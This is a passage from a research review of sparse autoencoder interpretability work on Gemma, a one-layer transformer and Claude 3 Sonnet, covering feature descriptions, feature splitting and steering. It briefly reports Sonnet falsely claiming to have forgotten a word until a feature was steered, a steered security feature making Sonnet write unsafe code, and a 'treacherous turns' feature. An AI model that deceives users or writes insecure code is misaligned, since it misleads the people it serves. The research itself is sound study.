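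Paulo and colleagues had found a similar case, a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple theme, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more understandable effects on the output. A low score on the usual tests may therefore mean only that the description covers the text that activates the feature, when its effect on the output would have been easier to describe.

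Output descriptions also helped with dead features, which never fire on the corpus a researcher has searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of dead Gemma features and wrote new prompts using the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those from the MLP layers. For most of the features that fired, one well-chosen token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of the dead features therefore respond to inputs that are just rare in the corpus, and a longer search might have missed them too.

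### Reading the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses no text, only the weights of the model and the SAE. It multiplies a feature's encoder direction, eᵢ, by the model's input vector for every token to find which tokens tend to switch the feature on. To find the tokens the feature promotes, it uses the unembedding as before.

They call a feature semantic if its tokens form a coherent group, meaning that the ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike, the model's vectors for them are similar, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens, and another has "trust" and "distrust".

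Averaged over all layers, 24 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B passed on the output side. These shares depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer pass each measure by construction. A feature that fails can still be meaningful. For example, a feature for sarcasm might be real but have no characteristic tokens.

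The pattern across layers is more informative because it hardly changes when the output-side cutoffs are changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features promote a coherent group of tokens, but over half do in the final layer. Many early features respond to a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the model. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix to read input tokens and score output tokens, both measures are high near the start and end of the model and low in the middle.

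Liu and Deng then tested their interpretation by switching features off. For each semantic feature, they measured how much the score of its top token changed, and compared this with the change from switching off a non-semantic feature of equal size that fired at the same place. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for the comparison features.

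They also found features that steer the next layer's attention by changing what a position attends to or how much attention it receives. They paired features chosen for their effect on what a position attends to with comparable features. In the typical pair, removing the chosen feature changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing the other. Highlighted text would show where such a feature fires, but not how it affects attention.

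### Descriptions from the direction alone

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August 2026, train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without any example text. (Other researchers have trained models to describe a whole activation vector instead of a single feature.) The prompt is always the same request for a description. At a chosen layer, they add the feature's direction to the vectors at several token positions:

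h becomes h + 0.2 × n × v

Here v is the direction scaled to length one, and n is the average length of the vectors at those positions. The later layers then produce the description.

An ordinary model can't do this reliably, so the researchers train those later layers on features that already have descriptions. They take these from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features, and use a language model to filter out the poor ones. They then test the system on features it has not seen, and another language model judges whether each new description agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. The results for Gemma 3 27B, as percentages that agree, were:

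| Test features | No training | 1,500 training examples | 48,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with good descriptions | 1.6 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 with very good descriptions | 1.2 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| 200 with very good descriptions, from the start of the dictionary | 2.5 | 74.0 | 80.5 |

The last group did best, perhaps because the SAE's own training prioritises features at the start of the dictionary. Smaller models did worse. On the first group, the 4B version reached about 38 per cent at best and the 1B version 20 per cent. The 27B system also worked without further training on a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer, agreeing with Neuronpedia on 64 per cent of features with good descriptions.

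Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once. Combining a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee gave "love of coffee". Reversing a direction did not produce the opposite meaning; "lessons learned" became "lesson plan". The researchers chose these examples themselves, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

The percentages measure agreement with Neuronpedia, whose descriptions come from top-activating examples and can have all the faults of that method. They also cover only features that passed the filter, so they provide little evidence about the many features that are hard to describe. The trained model can also disagree with Neuronpedia without being wrong. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model produced "forever". In the top-activating examples, the token with the highest activation is always "forever",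 so the trained model's description is probably better.

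## A one-layer model: 512 neurons decomposed into more than 4,000 features

Most of the features in these later studies come from sparse autoencoders, which became popular after Anthropic tried one on a model far smaller than GPT-2. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. A neuron or feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. Most neurons in this model are polysemantic, including one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

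Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons were monosemantic from the start. They let very few neurons fire at a time, in some models only one, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, because training favours a neuron that mixes features when this lowers the loss. Suppose four features occur equally often, never together, and each is followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers concluded that they had to separate the features after training.

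They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then ran 40 million passages through it and recorded the MLP's activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers. They trained the autoencoders on about 8 billion of these. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron.

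Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers set both groups aside, leaving 3,636 features. When they replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because the baseline is a model with all its MLP neurons set to zero, which may damage it unusually badly.

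### The display panel

Each feature has its own panel on a public web page. A histogram shows how often the feature fires at each strength. The passages below it come from the top of the activation range and from evenly spaced bands further down, so readers can see whether the weak activations have the same theme as the strong ones. An orange background marks the tokens on which the feature fires. Underlines show the effect of switching the feature off, with blue for tokens it had helped the model predict and red for tokens it had made harder to predict.

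The panel also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most and the neurons most closely related to it. One can find these neurons by looking for the largest entries in the feature's direction, or for neurons whose activations rise and fall with the feature's. Bricken and colleagues found the second method more reliable, perhaps because neurons differ in how strongly they typically fire.

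In the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Scott Alexander goes through the panel for feature 2663. Its strongest example is a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus with the words "as God sent a snow", and the other top examples are also uses of "God". The feature promotes the tokens "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla". The neuron that contributes most to it, number 407, has a machine-written description about non-English text and accented letters, so someone looking only at that neuron would have no reason to think of God. The promoted tokens also show that the feature doesn't separate the deity from the first syllable of "Godzilla", which the passages might not reveal.

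The format spread quickly. *SAE-VIS* announced an open-source library for making such panels and a second view, which lists the features most active on a given passage. Neuronpedia shows a similar panel for most of its features and now lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) still describe the feature display as an essential tool and introduce a counterpart for attention.

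### The Arabic-script feature

A panel suggests what a feature responds to. To test that suggestion across millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed features that respond to something a computer could recognise. One such feature, number 3450, seems to respond to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use.

Their test gives each string of text, s, the score

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

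This is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the corpus as a whole. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic script) equals P(Arabic script | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic script). P(s) then cancels, and the score becomes

log( P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) )

Arabic letters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so the researchers can set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if all the characters come from those blocks and to one in ten billion if any does not. Arabic script accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, which gives P(Arabic script). Using natural logarithms, a string in Arabic script scores about 6.6 and any other string of complete characters about −16.4, so the test is close to yes-or-no. Scores in between come from tokens that hold only part of a character. For these, the researchers count how often the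 token occurs in Arabic script. Since a feature can also respond to earlier text, they score several strings ending at each token and keep the highest result.

The first test is whether the feature is specific to Arabic script, because a polysemantic feature would fail it. Of the tokens on which the feature fires, 81 per cent are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the corpus. The figure rises with activation, from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent above an activation of 5. The weak activations on other text matter less than the strong ones, because in this model a feature's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation. But they may mean that the autoencoder has found a direction slightly different from the right one.

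Feature 3450 is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of text, it missed five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different feature fired on exactly those five. The model's tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and feature 3450 fires on the second while another feature fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, feature 3450's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic-script score, with negative scores set to zero. Both misses and false alarms lower the correlation. Even a feature that fired on exactly the right tokens would have a correlation below 1, because activations vary in strength while the score hardly does.

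Since the autoencoder's training ignores what the model does with its activations, an effect on the output that fits the feature's description is separate evidence that the feature belongs to the model. Bricken and colleagues looked for such an effect in three ways:

- They calculated how much the feature promotes each output token. Most tokens are near zero, but a small separate group far above the rest consists of Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them.
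- They switched the feature off by subtracting its activation times its direction from the MLP's activations. In the examples shown, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.
- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the feature at the highest activation they had observed. The text that the model then produced matched the description of the feature.

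The first method could mislead on its own, because the effect might be too small to matter or other features might cancel it. The second and third methods make such a mistake unlikely.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way this feature does. The researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron and found Arabic script in only one, which belonged to a neuron whose other examples were nearly all in English. The feature's direction has entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron that most closely follows the feature's activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of which is Arabic. It makes sense under superposition for languages to share a neuron, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so their features seldom interfere.

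### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other features. For Hebrew they again used Unicode blocks. For DNA, they treated a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼, and calculated P(s) as the product of the tokens' frequencies in the corpus. If a six-letter string consists of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens in the corpus, P(s) is one in ten billion, P(s | DNA) is one in 4,096, and the score is about 14.7. Base64 is a way of writing computer data with 64 characters: letters, digits, "+" and "/". For base64, each character has probability 1/64, so the same string scores about −1.9. The string therefore scores higher as DNA, even though all four letters are also valid in base64.

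The researchers also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, then searched its dictionary for the closest match to each of the first model's features.

| Feature | Correlation with the test | Correlation with closest feature in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

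The figure for base64 is low mostly because the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have a feature of their own. The DNA test is too strict because it rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation. In nearly all the displayed cases where the test and the feature disagreed, the text was DNA. Detection of Hebrew is divided between the Hebrew feature and another feature, which fires on the first half of a split character.

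The median feature in the dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. These close matches show that the features are not specific to one training run. However, both models learned from the same text, which could be why a feature appears in both.

Some features also form loops. In the 512-feature dictionary, the base64 feature makes tokens more likely that will activate it again if the model writes them. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, two features alternate, one firing on the words in capitals and the other on the underscores.

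### Rating the ordinary features

Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to test. No list of characters would identify text about fantasy games, for example, so for the rest of the dictionary they relied on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He first formed an interpretation from the whole panel and then awarded points:

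| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| Do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly smaller? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the single point is available only when the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. Jermyn rated 412 separate bands of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature band scored 12. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

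A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, even though the only rater had helped write the paper. Cunningham and colleagues also reported, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), that SAE features were easier to interpret than directions from other methods. Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, got similar results when he trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at made sense, and about 92 per cent of the ordinary features were spread over many neurons. But roughly 60 per cent of his dictionary was very rare features that he could not interpret, compared with 7 per cent of Anthropic's.

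Machine scoring gave a more confusing result. Bricken and colleagues had Claude describe features and simulate their activations, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4, but with examples from the whole activation range. Features scored better than neurons. The researchers then shuffled the model's weights, which destroys everything it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The resulting features had a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of them fire on every occurrence of a single token, which makes them easy to describe and predict.

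Human raters scored the trained model's features higher than the shuffled model's, partly because the ratings took into account which tokens a feature promotes. The trained model also did better in a second machine test, in which Claude used a feature's description to judge whether the feature would promote a given token. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, but did about as well as guessing for the shuffled model. An autoencoder can find tidy features that come from the text alone, so a feature's effect on the output is better evidence that it belongs to the model.

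### Feature splitting

The dictionary of 512 features has one feature for base64. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit feature is useful because the tokeniser normally joins adjacent digits, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The feature therefore promotes digits much less than other base64 tokens. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most strongly decoded to ordinary text, while those for the other two features didn't decode to anything readable. So the 512-neuron model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data, a distinction nobody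 had thought to look for.

Features for common words split too. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 features has one for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Some features also merge as the dictionary grows, so they do not form a neat family tree. A two-dimensional map of the dictionaries shows that the features resulting from a split keep similar directions. A San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet later split in a similar way.

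A model could instead have one feature for "the" and another for physics, and use both when it reads "the" in a physics paper. Bricken and colleagues think that combined features, such as one for "the" in physics, are at least partly real. With separate features, the model could only add together the scores that each gives to a possible next word. With a combined feature, it can predict more sharply which nouns follow "the" in physics.

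The autoencoder's sparsity penalty alone would also produce combined features. Suppose the model represents "the" and physics as two perpendicular directions of length one, and a token has both with strength 1. Two separate features rebuild the token's vector with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare features will therefore tend to add the combined feature, even if the model has only the two separate ones.

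However many pieces add up to a vector, their lengths total at least the length of the vector itself, so a single feature pointing straight at it gives the smallest total. Dorrell (2026) shows formally in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, as the dictionary grows, the best solution divides the data more and more finely, until every direction that occurs has its own feature. The number of such directions depends on how much text the researcher has collected, so it can't be the number of concepts in the model. Dorrell also proves that an ideal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another is already active. This explains why a general base64 feature doesn't remain alongside one for digits in base64, so we can't tell from the split whether the model has the general concept.

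These results describe perfect solutions, which real autoencoders only approach, but experiments have produced similar results. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports autoencoders that split an attribute with only two possible values into many features. In a toy version, the data formed two round clusters, and a large dictionary of suitably chosen random features achieved a lower loss than the obvious dictionary of two features.

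Bricken and colleagues were more hopeful. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features and that smaller ones summarise this set more coarsely, so the exact size matters little. They also allowed that the question might have no answer, for instance if some features form continuous families. Dorrell's result counts against the conjecture, at least for this kind of autoencoder. A larger dictionary can still be useful, since *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger ones learn entirely new features as well as variants of old ones.

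*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes another way to choose the number of features: pick the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the data. In its example, two on-off features can be split into three that never fire together: the first alone, the second alone, and both. The split version always has fewer active features, but its description is not always shorter. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure of total information but dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed.

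### The limits of one layer

In this model the MLP is the last step before the output, so a feature's direction translates almost directly into scores for the next token. This is why the tokens a feature promotes fit its description so well, and why the effect of switching a feature off is easy to interpret. In a deeper model, most features act through later layers. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the one-layer model's simple path to the output makes features more likely to be directions and the results less likely to carry over to larger models.

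A model this small also has few abstract features. Its features are mostly types of text, such as legal boilerplate or HTML, and particular tokens within them. The few that detect a person do so only in narrow contexts. The researchers found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that others had reported in a larger model trained on images and text. They could not tell from a one-layer model whether an autoencoder would separate such concepts as cleanly as it separates alphabets.

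The amount of computation required was another obstacle. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron has a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, so the autoencoder has 20 billion weights in total. Rare features might also appear only after the autoencoder had processed much of the model's own training text. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether the method would scale to state-of-the-art models.

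## Claude 3 Sonnet: what millions of features respond to

Anthropic answered the question of scale within eight months. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in the range Anthropic then sold. The paper came out in May 2024, and the researchers posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Anthropic keeps Sonnet's size secret, but the model can write programs, answer in many languages and read images, so its features could cover much more than alphabets and types of text.

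### Three dictionaries

The autoencoders read the residual stream halfway through the model. This vector is shorter than the list of neurons in an MLP layer, so training costs less, and the researchers expected to find abstract features around the middle. Since every earlier layer adds to it, a feature that several layers build together should also appear there in one piece. They trained three dictionaries:

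| Dictionary | Features | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

A feature counts as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. The 34M dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one, but only about four times as many live ones. Some features counted as dead may work but respond to something rare. If that thing appears on average once in 20 million tokens, the feature has about a 60 per cent chance of not firing in the sample.

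In every dictionary, fewer than 300 features fire on an average token, so an average live feature in the 34M dictionary fires on no more than about one token in 39,000. The reconstruction explains at least 65 per cent of the variance in activations from the middle of Sonnet, where always guessing the average vector would explain none. The features therefore miss up to 35 per cent of the variance, which no feature panel can show.

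### From list positions to bridges

Some features respond to form alone. Each feature in one group fires on a particular position in a list, whatever the item there, so the same feature can fire on a number in one row and a first name in another. These features don't fire on the first row, probably because the text so far gives no sign that it consists of lists. Other features respond to elements of code. When the researchers coloured a Python program according to which of these features fired, the result looked like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. Some of them also fire on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, a more distant one.

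Many features respond to a single person or country. Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin each have one, which fires on descriptions of the person and the relevant history as well as the name. Country features also respond to more than the country's name. The top examples for Belgium include a remark about waffles and chocolate and a headline about 500 days without a government.

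The Golden Gate Bridge has its own feature in the 34M dictionary. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature depends on the English name by taking the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and deleting any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in each of their examples.

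The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To find the feature from photographs, the researchers had to filter out others that fire strongly on almost any image. They discarded every feature that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature then ranked first. They picked their images by hand, so we can't tell from this result how often the feature fires on pictures of other things.

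A single word can activate several features with overlapping meanings. "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" most strongly activates the feature for that particular bridge. The next four strongest features respond to the word "bridge" in various languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A panel for any of these features would show the same phrase highlighted, so readers could tell the features apart only by the other examples in each panel.

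A broader feature, in the 1M dictionary, responds to transit infrastructure. It fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even on wormholes.

### Rating the match

To rate features that no list of characters can test, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, compare a feature's description with the text at about 1,000 of its activations. It used this scale:

- 0: the description has nothing to do with the passage.
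- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

They did this for the bridge and transit features and for two others, one that responds to brain science and one that responds to popular tourist attractions. Strong activations consistently matched the descriptions, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, the transit feature activates weakly on instructions telling a mechanic which through-holes to use for particular parts.

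The researchers offer several explanations for this decline. A feature's strength may reflect confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example the text is, and in either case the weak activations carry information. They could also be errors, caused by the autoencoder separating the features imperfectly or by interference from other features. Or the description of the feature may be slightly wrong, in ways that show mostly at low activations. A through-hole is a passage of sorts, so the weak activations in that example do seem related to the concept. But rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, so at least some of them contribute little.

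Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody knew how to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. The paper's only check uses the Wikipedia sentences and covers one feature.

The researchers also chose these four features because they were easy to describe. To judge more typical ones, they compared random features with random neurons. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream might simply rediscover single neurons from earlier layers, so they calculated the correlation between each feature in a random sample from the 1M dictionary and every neuron in those layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

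"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared 50 features with 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. Features also scored as more interpretable than neurons when a machine rated 100 of each, and on the 0-to-3 scale. All these comparisons are with single neurons, so they don't show whether a small group of neurons could be as interpretable as a feature.

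### Turning a feature up

To steer Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. They set one feature's activation to a chosen value, c, and keep everything else, including the error. Because the reconstruction is a sum, this amounts to

x becomes x + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's own activation and d is its direction, scaled to length one. They make this change at every token position and express c as a multiple of the highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

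Setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have. As with the Arabic feature, these effects are separate evidence for the features' descriptions.

The researchers suspect that steering needs such unnaturally high activations because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while steering changes only one. Setting a feature to around a hundred times its maximum activation typically turns the output to nonsense. The experiments therefore show which way a feature pushes the model, but are weak evidence of how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

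A simpler way to find a direction for steering is to average the activations on a few examples of a concept and subtract the average for a few examples without it. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, this method worked equally well in two and failed in five. The comparison favours features because it includes only cases where they had worked, and the simpler method might do better with more examples.

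### Errors in code

One feature in the 1M dictionary, number 1013764, fired almost continuously on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a short Python function. Templeton and colleagues then ruled out the simpler explanations one at a time:

- The feature might respond only to Python. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme.
- It might respond to any spelling mistake. But it did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions in English.
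- It might respond to spelling mistakes in code. But it also fired on a division by zero, and on an instruction to repeat the word "hello" minus one times.

The feature also fires on other examples from the corpus, including attempts to add text to a number and programs that assert that 1 equals 2. The label "errors in code" fits all of these. The researchers expect Sonnet to have other features for particular kinds of error, so this one may not fire on every bug.

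They then used steering to test whether the feature also affects what Sonnet writes. When they set the feature to three times its maximum while Sonnet read a correct program, Sonnet produced an error message. When they gave it the program with the misspelling and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet ignored the mistake and gave the answer 3, as the program would have done with "right" spelt correctly. When they added one more Python input prompt at the end of the text, Sonnet rewrote the function without the misspelling, though this result depended on the exact details of the prompt.

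Another feature in the same dictionary responds to functions that add. It fires on the name "bar" if the program defines bar as x + y, but not if it defines bar as x × y. The researchers also wrote programs in which bar only calls another function. The feature fired when bar called "foo", which adds, but not when it called "goo", which multiplies. Both programs contain the same plus sign, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

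Steering worked here too. Given a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet normally explains the steps and answers 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

### Inner conflict and other abstractions

Feature 284095 responds to people who are torn between options. Its top examples include a man "in a terrible quandary" and a computer hobbyist with mixed feelings about a lawsuit. The examples have no subject in common and use several different words for the conflict.

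Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and the inner conflict feature was active again just before the model replied that it had done so. Sonnet could not have forgotten the word, since it was still in the text the model was reading. When the researchers set the feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Setting a feature for openness and honesty to a high value also produced a truthful answer.

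The feature got its name from ordinary text about people. The experiment shows only that the feature was active and that strengthening it changed the answer, not that the model felt torn about lying.

The names of abstract features need checking against the features' top examples. One feature is named "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Its top examples include a company takeover that turns out to be a bait-and-switch, and internet platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market. A longer list in the same paper describes this feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the examples better. Another feature is named "Developing biological weapons" in the main text but "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the list, and readers would draw quite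 different conclusions from the two names.

Some of these abstract features also fire on images. One that responds to security holes in code fires on pictures of people getting past security measures. Another responds to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, and fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the researchers set the security-hole feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a program with a memory error that the model normally avoids.

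The researchers also asked Sonnet questions about itself and looked for features that fired on these but not on a similar question about the weather. They found features for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They warn that this doesn't show that the model is conscious or has bad intentions. A feature for emotions might be active, for example, because the model is telling the user that it has none. The text they used to interpret the features contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users, so examples from that text may not show everything the features do in a chat.

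### The features that affect the answer

A feature can fire strongly and still have little influence on the next word. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento", the right answer, relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to reach the answer.

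A display that ranks features by activation would place most of these far down the list. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the sentence, the California feature was 97th and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd.

Testing every feature like this is slow, because each one needs a separate run of the model. A quicker estimate, called attribution, multiplies a feature's activation by the effect that a small step in its direction would have:

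attribution = f × (g · d)

Here g is the gradient, or how much the difference between the two scores changes when the residual stream changes slightly. Across this sentence and one about a man who wants to be alone, attributions correlated with the measured effects at about 0.81, while activations correlated at only 0.12.

When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected. But the researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no steps in between.

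### Neighbours in the dictionary

Related features tend to have similar directions, which helps when there are millions of them. Templeton and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. Features close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Features further away respond to Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, which are also in California, and features further still respond to tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye.

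The neighbours of an immunology feature include groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines and other techniques. Legal immunity forms a separate group, far from the rest. The neighbours of the inner conflict feature include trade-offs, which are close to opposing principles and legal disputes but further from guilt and emotional struggle. The researchers chose these neighbourhoods, but anyone can look up others in the interactive display they published.

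The neighbourhoods also show how dictionaries of different sizes are related. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven. This is feature splitting, as in the one-layer model. But the larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake features in the same area, with no counterpart nearby in the 1M dictionary.

### Missing boroughs and rare elements

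Even the 34M dictionary lacks features for some of what Sonnet can recall. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, and can name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each feature responds to, and a human judge decided whether any description singled out the concept. A feature described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman feature, but it would just barely count if the description said "especially Richard Feynman". Results such as the 60 per cent figure therefore depend partly on how the descriptions are worded.

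The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, the model could represent New York City through two broader features, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. The researchers tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Elements that the training text often mentions nearly always had a feature, while rare ones usually had none. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was similar in all four categories. It was always slightly below

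1 / (number of live features)

This is about once in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary and once in 12 million for the 34M one. The researchers speculate that the pattern is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a large collection occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common. If a dictionary with N live features covered exactly the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest would be proportional to 1/N, as observed.

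By this rule, finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features, or 85 times as many as the 34M dictionary has. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, it would also need 85 times as much text. The computation needed for training grows with the number of features times the amount of text, so it would be about 7,000 times greater, assuming the share of dead features stayed the same. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimate that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

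Sonnet and the autoencoders learned from similar text, so a concept that is rare for one is also rare for the other. The frequency results alone therefore can't show whether Sonnet lacks a feature for a rare element or the autoencoder failed to find it. For the boroughs, Sonnet's detailed knowledge suggests that it has the features and the autoencoder missed them.

### GPT-4

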